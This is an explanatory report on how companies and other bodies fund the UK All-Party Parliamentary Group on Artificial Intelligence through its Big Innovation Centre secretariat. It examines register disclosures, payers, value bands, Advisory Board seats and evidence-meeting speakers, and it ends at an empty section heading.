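# Corporate sponsorship of the UK All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence

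## What is the group, and how does outside money reach it?

The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) is an informal group of British MPs and peers interested in AI. It dates from January 2017. The Big Innovation Centre, a London organisation, runs the group's meetings, publications and correspondence, and companies, universities and other bodies have paid the Centre for this work. The payments are lawful, and the group declares the service it receives in a public register, but critics argue that this kind of industry money shapes what Parliament hears about AI.

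### What an APPG can and cannot do

All-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) bring together members of both Houses around a topic, region or country. The Commons Committee on Standards, which is responsible for the rules on MPs' conduct, calls them informal in its report *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* and says they "are not official parliamentary bodies". The list of groups changes quickly. The charity mySociety compares successive editions of the register, and its *APPG Register Changes* shows 29 groups added and 21 removed between 12 January and 23 February 2026.

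An APPG can meet in Parliament, invite speakers, publish reports and press ministers to change policy, but it cannot legislate. Its influence is informal, though it can be real. King's College London's *All Party Parliamentary Groups*, a guide for researchers, cites a 2019 report by the group on youth affairs. The report prompted a Commons debate, where new bursary funding for youth work students was announced.

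Unlike an APPG, a select committee is an official committee of one of the Houses, with parliamentary staff and formal powers to take evidence. According to w4mp's *Guide to All Party Parliamentary Groups*, an older handbook for people who work for MPs, an outside sponsor may co-author an APPG's report, whereas only MPs sign off a select committee's.

APPG AI's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse with a select committee. Its main events are "evidence meetings", at which invited speakers address MPs and peers on one topic. The Big Innovation Centre's page *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat* describes these as formal gatherings whose results appear as a "Parliamentary Brief". Allison Gardner, the Labour MP who now co-chairs APPG AI, is also a member of the Commons science and technology select committee, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial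 experts showcase AI leadership in Parliament*. The committee's formal powers back her questions to its witnesses, but not her questions at APPG AI meetings.

### The group and its officers

APPG AI grew out of an extraordinary general meeting in 2016 and began work in January 2017. It joined Parliament's official Register of All-Party Parliamentary Groups (the Register) on 29 March 2017. Its registered purpose is to address the economic, social and ethical implications of developing and using AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence APPG*, a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. The group's current brochure, *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has a more enthusiastic tone. In it, the group wants to "unleash the full potential of AI" in every part of the economy, provided that people use it responsibly. The change of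 tone may mean little, because brochures and register entries are written for different reasons.

For most of its first seven years the group had many officers. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP, was the chair and registered contact, and the vice-chairs came from several parties and from the crossbenches of the Lords. Fifteen officers left on 13 December 2023, two months after new rules for APPGs came into force. In January 2024 Dawn Butler (Labour) and Dean Russell (Conservative) joined as vice-chairs.

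Neither Metcalfe nor Russell returned to the Commons after the general election of July 2024. The group held an annual general meeting on 21 October 2024, and its programme of that month, *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), listed Gardner and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones as co-chairs. Both still held the post in June 2026, when Butler and Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative, were vice-chairs, and Lord Taylor of Warwick and Baroness Uddin were "honorary" vice-chairs. APPG AI listed another 30 MPs and 13 peers as members.

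### The Big Innovation Centre

The Big Innovation Centre describes itself as a think tank and calls the organisations it works with clients and partners. Its chief executive is Professor Birgitte Andersen, whom the pre-election Register also listed as the group's public contact. The Centre has been APPG AI's secretariat since 2017, and on its page *Driving digital transformation with APPGs* it offers the same service to two more groups, on blockchain and on digital finance.

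A secretariat is the outside body that does an APPG's administrative work. According to the 2026 brochure, the Centre's duties for APPG AI are delivering the programme, organising the outputs, "advocacy and outreach", and managing relationships with stakeholders and partners. The programme normally includes at least six evidence meetings a year and four meetings of the Advisory Board, the panel of outside organisations that advises the group on its programme. Parliamentarians chair the sessions, while the Centre does much of the work of arranging them and recruits the organisations that pay.

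The Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Summary of investigation* (2023) concludes, "based on assurances received", that the Centre had not carried out unregistered consultant lobbying as defined in statute. The Centre's assurance was that the officers of its APPGs, all parliamentarians, handle every communication with ministers. The Registrar had asked the Centre in May 2023 about its communications on behalf of clients, after an article in *The Guardian* about an event hosted by the blockchain group. The Registrar sent the same letter three times, opened a formal investigation in August, issued an Information Notice in September, and received a substantive reply three weeks later. The case closed on 23 October.

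The finding clears the Centre of a narrow charge, because the law covers only a business that communicates with a minister, a permanent secretary or an equivalent official on behalf of a paying client. Arranging for a client to address backbench MPs and peers falls outside that definition, whoever pays. The Centre's statement that it has "never been listed as a lobbying entity" is therefore consistent with the Registrar's decision, but it has little bearing on whether a client can pay to be heard in Parliament.

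### From payment to Register entry

An organisation pays the Big Innovation Centre, which uses its staff and resources to run APPG AI. No cash passes to the group, which declares the Centre's work in the Register as a "benefit in kind", meaning support in the form of a service.

The 2024–25 entry, for example, lists the Big Innovation Centre as the source of the benefit. The description uses the standard wording that the Centre "is paid by the following to act as the group's secretariat", followed by nineteen names. The entry also gives the period covered, the dates on which the group received and registered the benefit, and a single value band of £90,001 to £91,500.

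Other groups take money directly. The edition of mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* that runs to April 2026 lists payments to the Parliamentary Engineering Group separately under "Financial Benefits", each with its payer, exact sum and date, including £5,000 from Thales and £5,000 from Sizewell C. APPG AI's record up to the 2024 election had nothing under that heading, so Parallel Parliament correctly notes that "no direct financial benefits are on record". A reader who saw only that note would conclude that the group took no company money, although its secretariat depended on such money.

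The indirect route also gives the public less detail. A reader can find out what Thales gave the engineering group, but for APPG AI the Register lists the payers and gives one band for the whole service, so a reader cannot tell how much each payer contributed. A reader also cannot tell whether the payments added up to more or less than the declared value, because the band measures what the group received rather than what the payers gave the Centre.

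APPG AI's arrangement is ordinary in Westminster. Policy Connect, Whitehouse Communications and other bodies act as secretariats for groups on health, media and assistive technology on the same basis, with similar lists of payers.

### The disclosure rules

The Committee on Standards writes and updates the Guide to the Rules on APPGs, and the Commons approves changes to the rules themselves. The current rules followed the Committee's inquiry into outside influence on the groups. The government asked MPs to approve them on 19 July 2023, and the motion in Hansard's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2023) set a start date of 16 October that year, so the rules predate the 2024 Parliament. The Committee's notice *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023) provided for transitional arrangements, and APPG AI changed its officers between December 2023 and January 2024.

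Some of the rules aim to reduce the number of groups. An MP may be an officer of no more than six groups, and a group must have at least 20 members, a minimum that APPG AI easily exceeds. The Conservative MP Christopher Chope read both rules to the House during the July debate, and his *Chris Requests Broader Availability of The Guide On APPG Rules* reproduces the exchange.

Parliament reissues the Register "every 6 weeks or so", according to its page *Register of All-Party Parliamentary Groups*. Under the rules on money, the Register lists a direct payment as an exact figure and a benefit in kind in a band £1,500 wide. The lowest band in use is £1,501 to £3,000, so a small benefit, such as the use of a room for an afternoon, will normally not appear.

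Some entries name everyone who pays for a group's secretariat, while others give only the word "Secretariat" and a pair of dates. The 2026 entry for the group on data centres at first had only that word, with a value of £24,001 to £25,500. The June 2026 edition of mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* shows that a correction on 29 May raised the value to £39,001 to £40,500 and added that a communications firm, iNHouse, "is paid by Google and ARK Data Centres" to do the work. A bare entry therefore does not prove that a secretariat funds its own work. APPG AI's entries have taken both forms over the years.

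Groups must also report annually. In mySociety's data, the deadline is sixteen months after a group's first general meeting of the cycle. APPG AI's last deadline was 21 February 2026, and its next is 21 February 2027. Under paragraph 67(b) of the Guide, a group must also publish its list of members on its website or, if it has no website, supply the list on request. The Labour MP Nick Smith cited this rule in an October 2024 written answer and specified that the list covers external members as well as parliamentarians (UK Parliament, *Parliamentary Written Question*, 2024).

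The House of Commons' *The Code of Conduct* makes one MP, the group's chair and registered contact, responsible for ensuring that "the Group and any secretariat observe the rules". The Code binds MPs, so it applies to the Big Innovation Centre only through that MP. Peers may be officers, but the Committee on Standards excludes them from being the chair for this purpose, so the duty presumably falls to Gardner rather than Lord Clement-Jones.

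### The group's claims about its status

Against this background, two statements in the 2026 brochure stand out: that APPG AI "functions as the only permanent, authoritative voice within the UK Parliament" on all AI matters, and that the Big Innovation Centre "is appointed by the UK Parliament" as secretariat.

Taken literally, the claim about the group's voice is wrong on each count. An APPG has no official status, so it has no authority to speak for Parliament. The science and technology select committee, which does have official status, also covers AI. The group's permanence is doubtful too, because APPGs have to form again after a general election. The aviation group, for instance, has declared £4,843 received from the "APPG on Aviation in the previous Parliament", as if from a separate body.

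The brochure may be claiming only that APPG AI is the one standing APPG devoted to AI as a whole. The Centre's website calls all APPGs "permanent voices within the UK parliament on subject matters", apparently meaning that they continue from year to year and do not close after a single inquiry. Few readers would take this modest meaning from the brochure's wording, though it does disclose that APPGs are informal just before making the claim. When a professor at the University of Sheffield joined the Advisory Board, the university's announcement, *Sheffield Experts to Shape National AI Policy through APPG Advisory Board*, repeated the claim almost word for word, directly after describing the group as informal.

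The brochure's statement that Parliament appointed the Centre is harder to defend. Members of the two Houses run APPGs themselves, as the brochure also explains, and secretariats change group by group. Early in 2026, for example, the Register showed that the carbon monoxide group had replaced Policy Connect with a firm called Palace Yard Events. Parliament's own Committee on Standards treats secretariats as outsiders. In *Committee announces new proposals to tighten rules and improve transparency*, it recommended that nobody registered as an external secretariat should hold a parliamentary pass. Elsewhere, the brochure says only that the Centre "is appointed as the Group's Secretariat", which fits the facts. Adding Parliament's name gives the Centre an official standing that the rules do not, and is most likely to mislead organisations deciding whether to pay.

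## Who paid for the secretariat, and how much?

The Register has listed 33 organisations as paying the Big Innovation Centre for its work on APPG AI, counting the law firm Olswang and its merged successor, CMS Cameron McKenna Nabarro Olswang, as one. The declared value of that work peaked at about £150,000 for 2020 and was between £73,000 and £92,000 for each year from 2021 to 2025. No entry shows how much any one organisation paid, and several, including the one for 2026, do not name the payers.

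### The record from 2017 to 2026

Parliament publishes the Register one edition at a time, so covering several years requires several sources. Parallel Parliament lists every APPG AI entry from January 2017 to the 2024 election, with the payers but not the values. Values for 2020 to 2022 are still available in a database that the GitHub user simonw extracted from Sky News's Westminster Accounts, a search tool for money in politics. Each row links to the Register edition its figure comes from. For entries since October 2024, mySociety's comparisons of successive editions give both payers and values.

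| Period | Paying organisations named | Value band |
|---|---|---|
| 23 Jan 2017 – 22 Jan 2018 | Barclays, BP, Deloitte, KPMG, Olswang, Oxford University, PwC | Not found |
| 10 July 2017 – 9 July 2018 | None (two entries: secretariat; evidence gathering, research, printing, workshops and panels) | Not found |
| 10 July 2018 – 9 July 2019 | None | Not found |
| 10 July 2019 – 9 July 2020 | None | Not found |
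| 13 Jan 2020 – 12 Jan 2021 | Blue Prism, British Standards Institution, CMS, Creative England, Deloitte, Dufrain, Megger Group, Microsoft, Omni Telemetry, Oracle, Osborne Clarke, PwC, Rialto | £148,501–£150,000 (secretariat); £9,001–£10,500 (running costs) |
| 13 Jan 2021 – 12 Jan 2022 | British Standards Institution, Capita, CMS, Deloitte, Dufrain, Osborne Clarke, PwC | £85,501–£87,000 |
| 13 Jan 2022 – 12 Jan 2023 | The same seven | £87,001–£88,500 |
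| 13 Jan 2023 – 12 Jan 2024 | British Standards Institution, Brunel University London, CMS, Deloitte, EY, Osborne Clarke, PwC | £73,501–£75,000 (inferred) |
| 13 Jan 2024 – 12 Jan 2025 | The same seven as in 2023 | £73,501–£75,000 (inferred) |
| 21 Oct 2024 – 20 Oct 2025 | Deloitte, EY, WindWorkX, CMS, Osborne Clarke, BT Group, Capgemini, Cognizant, Duolingo, Favom, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Uptitude, Santander, Brunel University London, Queen Mary University of London, Innovate UK, British Standards Institution, Centre for the Governance of AI, AMI Limited | £90,001–£91,500 |
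| 21 Oct 2025 – 25 Jan 2026 | No entry | No entry |
| 26 Jan 2026 – 20 Oct 2026 | None | £49,501–£51,000 |

The database lists one figure per entry, such as £148,501. These figures match the lower limits of the Register's £1,500 bands, so the table adds the upper limits.

The bands for 2023 and 2024 are inferred from Cast from Clay's *Most Funded APPGs*, a consultancy's dashboard of Parliament's data. It gives APPG AI £74,000 in both June 2023 and May 2024, and £91,000 in June 2025. The band for June 2025 is known, and £91,000 is its midpoint, rounded to the nearest thousand. The same rule reproduces the dashboard's 2025 figures for the groups on carbon monoxide, health and assistive technology. The only band whose midpoint rounds to £74,000 is £73,501 to £75,000. Cast from Clay's *Methodology* calls the dashboard experimental and says an OpenAI model sorted the entries into categories, but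 the match with known bands suggests that the sums are reliable.

The value bands for the five entries that began in 2017, 2018 and 2019 are missing. Parallel Parliament omits values, and the other compilations start too late. The Register editions from those years should contain the bands.

Adding up the rows would give a misleading total because some periods overlap. Groups have to form again after each general election, and a new series of entries starts soon afterwards, but the old end dates remain on the record. The January 2024 entry is listed as running until January 2025, although that Parliament ended in May 2024. Cast from Clay's three-year total of £239,000 for APPG AI includes this entry at its full annual value, so it probably overstates the work done.

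### How the list of payers changed

The first seven payers were a bank, an oil company, a university, a law firm and three of the "Big Four" accountancy firms. The next four entries named no payers. In January 2020 the group named thirteen, and it listed all of them twice because it made a second entry for running costs such as printing, outside venues and travel. The two entries totalled between £157,502 and £160,500, the largest sum for any period with a known value.

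A year later, seven of the thirteen had left the list, including Microsoft, Oracle and the automation software company Blue Prism. Only Capita, an outsourcing company, had joined. The value of the secretariat fell by about 42 per cent, roughly in line with the number of payers. The list then hardly changed for four years, except in 2023, when Brunel University London and EY replaced Capita and the data consultancy Dufrain.

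An entry may omit organisations that paid during its period, because an organisation can start paying after the group has registered the benefit. The group can then update the entry. According to mySociety, the health group did this in April 2026, when it added the Independent Pharmacies Association to a list it had registered two months earlier.

In October 2024, the list grew from seven to nineteen. Thirteen new payers joined, and only PwC, which had been on every previous list, left.

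Deloitte is the only organisation listed under the same name in all seven lists that name payers. CMS is also in all seven if Olswang's 2017 listing is counted as its own. The British Standards Institution and the law firm Osborne Clarke have been in every list since 2020, and each list includes at least two of the Big Four. The regular payers are mostly firms that advise other organisations, while most technology companies appear in only some of the lists.

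### The 2024–25 entry

The entry for 21 October 2024 to 20 October 2025 is the fullest and most recent to name payers. Its band of £90,001 to £91,500 averages £4,737 to £4,816 for each of the nineteen organisations.

The figure of £4,776 assumes that every organisation paid an equal share, but actual payments may have differed. The entry gives one band for the whole service, so it would be the same if eighteen organisations had paid £1,000 each and one had paid about £73,000. Equal shares are not especially likely, because the payers range from Deloitte and Santander to two universities and several small companies. Byline Times (2025) criticised this feature of the rules, arguing that companies such as News Corp and Lockheed Martin can conceal the size of their contributions by funding a secretariat instead of the group itself. Whatever the payers' reasons for using this route, APPG AI's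 entry does not show how much each contributed.

The payments need not add up to the declared value either. The Centre might have collected more than £91,500 and kept a surplus, or spent some of the money on other work. It might also have collected less and covered the difference itself. The group on events is an example of a secretariat only partly covered by outside money. According to mySociety, its entry describes the agency Davies Tanner as only "partly funded" by an outside payer, but gives a single value of £22,501 to £24,000 for the secretariat.

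Another reason for caution is that the 2024–25 value was largely a forecast. APPG AI registered the benefit on 6 November 2024, about two weeks into the one-year period it covered and before the Centre had done most of the work.

The mean declared value per payer was more than £12,000 in 2021 and 2022, and about £10,600 in 2023 and early 2024. It then fell by more than half, because the number of payers almost tripled while the total declared value rose by only about 22 per cent. The Centre may have lowered its fees to attract more organisations, or introduced different rates for large and small ones. Its receipts may also have grown faster than the value of the service. The Register is consistent with all of these explanations.

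### What kinds of organisation paid

The nineteen payers in 2024–25 fall into these groups:

- **Consultancies and accountants:** Deloitte, EY and WindWorkX.
- **Law firms:** CMS and Osborne Clarke.
- **Technology and telecoms companies:** BT Group, Capgemini, Cognizant, Duolingo, Favom, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Uptitude.
- **Banks:** Santander.
- **Universities:** Brunel University London and Queen Mary University of London.
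- **Public, standards and research bodies:** Innovate UK, the British Standards Institution and the Centre for the Governance of AI.
- **Unclassified:** AMI Limited, whose name is too general to identify its business.

Some of these labels are debatable. For instance, Capgemini and Cognizant sell consultancy as well as IT services, but in its 2026 brochure APPG AI lists both under "Industry & Technology", and lists the lesser-known WindWorkX with the legal and advisory firms.

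On this count, fourteen of the nineteen payers are commercial companies. The other five include Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, so a public body was helping to pay for a group that tries to influence government policy. They also include the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit that researches how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, and the British Standards Institution, which writes technical standards, including standards for AI.

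The companies mostly use AI, build it into services for clients, or advise others on it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which are among the developers of the most advanced models, do not appear in any list from 2017 to 2025. The closest to an exception is Microsoft, which was listed in 2020, a year after it first invested in OpenAI. Meta's public policy director for northern Europe sat on the Advisory Board in June 2026, but this does not prove that Meta paid, and the 2026 entry lists no payers.

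Large technology companies fund the secretariats of other parliamentary groups. Google is one of two payers for the data centres group, and Microsoft was listed as a payer for the assistive technology group in both 2020 and 2025–26. Their absence from APPG AI's recent lists therefore does not reflect a general policy of avoiding such payments. Because of that absence, criticism of APPG AI's funding, at least for the years with named payers, has to concern the interests of consultancies, law firms and technology suppliers more than those of the leading AI developers.

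### Comparison with other groups

APPG AI's secretariat is more expensive than most groups', but not the most expensive. The table compares six groups whose secretariats had outside funders, for periods that began in October or November 2024. The names and values come from mySociety, and the same cautions apply to these means as to APPG AI's.

| Group | Secretariat | Payers | Value band | Mean per payer |
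|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Monoxide | Policy Connect | 7 | £127,501–£129,000 | £18,214–£18,429 |
| Assistive and Accessible Technology | Policy Connect | 24 | £111,001–£112,500 | £4,625–£4,688 |
| Artificial Intelligence | Big Innovation Centre | 19 | £90,001–£91,500 | £4,737–£4,816 |
| Health | Policy Connect | 13 | £72,001–£73,500 | £5,539–£5,654 |
| Adult Social Care | Healthcomms Consulting | 15 | £63,001–£64,500 | £4,200–£4,300 |
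| British Buses | Beyond2050 | 2 | £39,001–£40,500 | £19,501–£20,250 |

The four groups with long lists of payers have means of between about £4,200 and £5,700 per payer. The two groups with narrow industrial backing have means of £18,000 or more. In the buses group, both payers are bus manufacturers. By this measure, APPG AI looks like a broad membership scheme, with no single industry obviously paying for the whole service, although the Register data do not rule out one dominant contributor.

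Many groups declare far less than APPG AI. The carers group valued its secretariat in the lowest band, £1,501 to £3,000. Cast from Clay ranks APPG AI eleventh by its total for 2023 to 2025, well behind the group on anti-corruption and responsible tax, which had £537,000. In the June 2025 figures alone, seven of the fifty groups in the ranking were ahead of APPG AI. The dashboard lists "1 funder" for APPG AI each year because it counts the Big Innovation Centre as the source and leaves out the organisations that pay the centre, so it understates how many interests are behind the group.

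The declared value of a secretariat evidently depends heavily on what the secretariat does and how it prices that work, so a high value does not necessarily mean that payers are generous. The carbon monoxide group changed its secretariat after October 2025, and the declared value fell from £127,501–£129,000 to £49,501–£51,000, even though six of the seven previous payers stayed and two others joined.

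### The gap in 2025–26 and the latest entry

APPG AI's 2024–25 entry expired on 20 October 2025 but stayed in the Register for some months. According to mySociety, the 23 February 2026 edition removed the entry and listed no registrable benefits for the group.

This did not prove that the payments had stopped, because an old entry drops out whether or not a new one is ready to replace it. The same edition removed the carers group's secretariat entry, which had expired in December 2025, and the entries for three receptions that advertising bodies had provided for the advertising group in January 2025. Both groups then had no registrable benefits listed.

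APPG AI's new entry, registered on 30 March 2026, appeared in the next edition, of 13 April. mySociety gives the description only as "Secretariat", the source as the Big Innovation Centre, the period as 26 January to 20 October 2026, and the value as £49,501 to £51,000.

The start date is the day of the group's annual general meeting, which leaves 97 days, from 21 October 2025 to 25 January 2026, without a declared secretariat. Other groups that met late dated their new entries from the end of the old ones. For example, the adult social care group met on 20 January 2026, but its entry runs from 16 October 2025. The Centre may have done too little for APPG AI in those weeks to reach the registration threshold of just over £1,500, or the group may have dated the entry from the meeting at which it renewed its officers.

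The new value is nearly half below the previous one, but it covers only 268 days. At the same rate, a full year would come to between £67,000 and £70,000, about a quarter less than in 2024–25.

The loss of the names matters more for anyone studying the group's funding, because without them the entry does not show whether the nineteen organisations were still paying, whether others had replaced them, or whether the Centre was meeting the cost itself. The bare entries of 2017 to 2019 leave the same uncertainty, and such an entry can later be corrected to add payers, as happened with the data centres group.

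APPG AI had made no such correction by 29 June 2026. Neither the comparison for the 18 May edition nor mySociety's for the 29 June edition lists a change to the group's entry, so the April wording still stood. The period covered by the entry ended on 20 October 2026, and these editions are too early to show whether the group has renewed the entry or named its payers again.

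## What do paying organisations receive?

Organisations that pay the Big Innovation Centre normally get a seat on APPG AI's Advisory Board. All nineteen organisations that paid in 2024–25 had a seat in October 2024, and eighteen still had one in May 2025. Some have also had speakers at evidence meetings, though the Centre does not clearly offer this as a benefit.

### Membership

In an undated leaflet, APPG AI offers anyone a free account with access to its publications, videos and the online version of its evidence meetings. Standard membership costs £250 a year, or £500 for two years, and adds priority booking for in-person meetings and the annual reception. Members can also post on the group's online forum, add their own publications to its library and host fringe events, for which "special rules apply".

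Neither tier includes a seat on the Advisory Board. The fees are far too small to account for the figures in the Register. Nineteen standard memberships would bring in £4,750 a year, about 5 per cent of the secretariat's declared value in 2024–25, so the organisations named in the Register almost certainly paid on other terms.

The leaflet advertises an "Opportunity to Impact the financial, social, political and regulatory future" with AI. A 2021 version has the same two tiers, without a price, and nearly the same slogan, but in it APPG AI promised an impact through "Blockchain and other emerging technologies". The Centre presumably copied the text from a leaflet for its blockchain group. The slogan looks like stock sales copy, so it is weak evidence of what a member could achieve.

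### Sponsorship in 2023–24

Larger supporters had a separate arrangement. In its programme for 2023–24, APPG AI described itself as "sustained by sponsorship and membership", with no support from the national budget. Sponsorship went towards research, publications, events, videos, "sourcing fantastic speakers" and "policy impact", among other things. The programme did not list a price for the sponsorship package, and organisations had to email the secretariat for details.

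A page of acknowledgements near the front listed thirteen sponsors: AMI Limited, the British Standards Institution, Brunel University London, BT, CMS, Cognizant, Deloitte, Duolingo, EY, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Innovate UK, Osborne Clarke and Rialto. Each had one representative on the Advisory Board, which had no other members because the programme reserved it for representatives of "our Partner organisations".

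The list of sponsors differs from the Register's list of payers for the same period. Of the seven payers that Parallel Parliament reproduces for both 2023 and 2024, six were among the thirteen sponsors. The seventh, PwC, was neither a named sponsor nor on the board. Seven sponsors were missing from the Register: AMI Limited, BT, Cognizant, Duolingo, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Innovate UK and Rialto.

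The difference may have an ordinary explanation. These sponsors may have supported events or publications rather than the secretariat, given something other than money, or joined after the group registered its 2023 benefit. Joining late is less likely to explain their absence from the January 2024 entry, because the programme lists officers who left in December 2023 and so probably predates that entry.

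Thirteen payers were new to the Register's list in October 2024, but six of them had already appeared as sponsors in the 2023–24 programme, so the Register overstates the growth in support that month.

### The current partnership offer

The Centre now sells a broader package. Big Innovation Centre's *Strategic Corporate Partnerships* offers companies:

- representation on APPG AI's Advisory Board, with four board meetings a year;
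- participation in "multiple policy roundtables and evidence discussions";
- access to the Centre's annual programme of forums;
- associate participation for up to four more colleagues.

The Centre does not publish a price for this offer or for the earlier sponsorship package, so the only published price is the membership fee.

The phrase "evidence discussions" could mean a place in the audience, a chance to ask questions or an invitation to give evidence, and a company reading the page might reasonably hope for an invitation. The page promises "dialogue with policymakers, regulators, and parliamentarians" and has a heading "Policy Dialogue and Influence", but it does not promise private meetings with MPs or help with amendments and parliamentary questions. The Big Innovation Centre goes further on its secretariat page, where it presents APPG AI as a "unique opportunity" for industry and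 academics to engage in "policymaking and legislative processes".

Much of the package has little to do with Parliament. Partners also get access to the Centre's work on intellectual property and the "intangible economy", the part of the economy based on assets such as patents, data and brands. So a company could value the partnership mainly for its business contacts.

The University of Sheffield's arrangements resemble this offer. When James Marshall, who directs its Centre for Machine Intelligence, joined the Advisory Board, the university announced that four colleagues would join as delegates, the number the partnership allows. But the announcement does not mention a fee, and APPG AI may give the same allowance to members that do not pay.

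### What the Advisory Board does

APPG AI counts the board as one of four parts of its "governance", alongside its parliamentary officers, its parliamentary members and the secretariat. The 2023–24 programme gave the board's purpose as "to co-set strategy on topics" and to comment on the group's output in each board member's area of expertise. Later programmes are less blunt. The May 2025 programme assigns the board a "critical role" in giving feedback, offering direction and "shaping effective strategies" with the parliamentary officers.

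In 2023 and 2024 the group scheduled four one-hour board meetings a year. Some were immediately before an evidence meeting. On 15 May 2023, for example, the board was due to meet at 4.30pm and the evidence meeting was due to start at 5.30pm. The December meetings were followed by a Christmas reception in Parliament that lasted until 10pm. Board members who stayed would have had more time with parliamentarians at the reception than at the board meeting.

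It is hard to tell how much influence the board has, because the programmes give the dates of its meetings but not what it advised or whether the officers took the advice. In October 2024, APPG AI planned sessions on self-driving vehicles for June 2025 and on Britain's global position in AI for September. By May 2025, it had replaced them with sessions on intellectual property and military AI. The board was due to meet at least twice in between, but it may not have prompted either change. The government had opened a consultation on copyright and AI in the meantime, which would be enough to explain the new June session on intellectual property.

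Companies send different kinds of staff to the board. In May 2025, BT, Duolingo, IFS, Meta and Onfido had representatives from policy, government relations or external affairs. Deloitte sent its chief AI officer, and Santander sent the chief information officer of its homes business. Capgemini and Cognizant sent their heads of public sector, a title that usually means running a company's work for government clients. For those two companies, a seat offers a voice on regulation and contact with people who influence the government, a major customer.

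### How far the board and the payers overlap

The May 2025 board had 24 members, each from a different organisation. Eighteen of these organisations were among the nineteen that mySociety records as payers for October 2024 to October 2025:

- **Companies:** AMI Limited, BT, Capgemini, CMS, Cognizant, Deloitte, Duolingo, EY, Favom, Osborne Clarke, Santander, Uptitude and WindWorkX.
- **Other bodies:** the British Standards Institution, Brunel University London, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Innovate UK and Queen Mary University of London.

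Paying organisations held three-quarters of the board seats. The only one without a seat was Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which had been on the board in October 2024 and may have left.

The overlap was greatest at the start of the period covered by the Register entry and has since decreased. The table compares four boards with the same nineteen payers.

| Board | Members | From the nineteen payers | Payers without a seat | Other members |
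|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 20 | 19 | None | Onfido |
| May 2025 | 24 | 18 | Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Automated Analytics, GenAirate, IFS, Meta, Onfido, University of Surrey |
| November 2025 | 22 | 16 | AMI Limited, Duolingo, Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Automated Analytics, GenAirate, IFS, Meta, Onfido, University of Sheffield |
| June 2026 | 20 | 13 | AMI Limited, Duolingo, EY, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Innovate UK, Osborne Clarke | Future of Life Institute, IFS, Meta, OC&C Strategy Consultants, University of Sheffield, University of Surrey, Wazoku |

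The October 2024 figures and the Centre's own offers leave little doubt that paying organisations receive a seat, but not everyone with a seat necessarily pays. Onfido, an identity-checking company, was on three of the four boards, but the Register has never listed it as a payer. Meta and IFS, a business software company, had joined by May 2025, after the group registered its nineteen names. The group had not added either company by February 2026, when mySociety recorded the entry's removal. The newer members may have sat on the board without paying, or paid for something the entry did not cover.

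The board's membership has changed considerably, although APPG AI calls the board "permanent". Only six of the thirteen organisations on the 2023–24 board were still there in June 2026: the British Standards Institution, Brunel, BT, CMS, Cognizant and Deloitte. Between May and November 2025, AMI Limited, Duolingo and the University of Surrey left and the University of Sheffield joined, according to APPG AI's November list. Surrey had returned by June 2026 with a different representative.

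The June 2026 board is smaller than the May 2025 board and has a slightly different balance. APPG AI sorts its twenty members into nine from industry and technology, four from law and professional services, four from universities and three from "governance and standards". The last group consists of the British Standards Institution, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. The institute's arrival puts a prominent critic of the leading AI developers on the same board as one of those developers, Meta. Thirteen of the twenty members are still commercial organisations, and none is a trade union, a consumer group or a body representing writers or artists.

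### Speakers at evidence meetings

Organisations that gave evidence can be compared with the payers for only the three meetings below, whose published briefs turned up in general searches for the group's documents. Briefs from other meetings were not searched for systematically. The three are a small share of the meetings since January 2024 and may not be typical.

The earliest was about AI in government. It probably took place on 20 January 2025, the date in the group's programmes. The brief's file name gives January 2024, but Allison Gardner, who attended as co-chair, was not yet an MP then. The outside experts named in a photograph in APPG AI (2025) include David Fearne of Cognizant and Jon Atkin of Favom, both from paying organisations. They also include Rachel Astall of Beam and Cosmina Dorobantu of the Alan Turing Institute, whose organisations were not on the list of payers.

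Payers were more prominent on 5 June 2025, at a meeting on privacy with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. The group photograph published by APPG AI (2026) shows four specialists, from Deloitte, Osborne Clarke, Santander and North Yorkshire Council, in a row beside the Commissioner, John Edwards. These four were probably the ones who gave evidence, and three of them represented paying organisations. The photograph also includes people from Innovate UK, Uptitude and WindWorkX, so at least six of the nineteen payers had someone at the meeting.

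The third meeting, on 26 January 2026, had a different mix. APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026) lists five evidence givers:

- Yann LeCun, of AMI Labs and New York University;
- Viv Kendon, of the University of Strathclyde;
- Mihaela van der Schaar, of the University of Cambridge;
- Bob De Caux, of IFS;
- Mark Taylor, of Osborne Clarke.

Only Taylor's firm, Osborne Clarke, was among the 2024–25 payers, and it may no longer have been paying because that entry had expired three months earlier. IFS was on the board but not on the list of payers. AMI Labs, a start-up that LeCun had only recently founded, could be confused with AMI Limited, which had been a sponsor since at least the 2023–24 programme.

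These counts cannot show that payment led to an invitation. A bank's head of data and privacy is an obvious choice for a meeting on privacy, and an IT company that works for public bodies has relevant experience of AI in government. Either might have received an invitation without paying. But payment could still matter without any explicit exchange, because the Centre helps to arrange the meetings and already knows its partners' experts, some of them from the board meetings where topics come up. A better test would compare how often each organisation spoke before and after it began to pay, and how often similar organisations that never paid received invitations.

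Paying organisations that give evidence reach a small audience in person and potentially a larger one in print. The photograph from January 2026 shows five of the roughly fifty parliamentarians the group listed, including both co-chairs, although others may have attended. The Centre then published a 50-page "Parliamentary Brief" with a biography of each speaker and a section on their evidence. Osborne Clarke's evidence took up about five pages, the same as the evidence from the two professors from Strathclyde and Cambridge.

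## Does the money shape Parliament's debate on AI?

Organisations that sponsor APPG AI gain access to parliamentarians, and in February 2024 the group's Advisory Board discussed AI regulation with a minister. There is much less evidence that this access changes what Parliament says or does. In 2023 the group called for stricter regulation than Deloitte, its most regular sponsor, seemed to want. Select committees, which use Parliament's own staff, have since done the most prominent questioning of AI companies.

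### The case against paid secretariats

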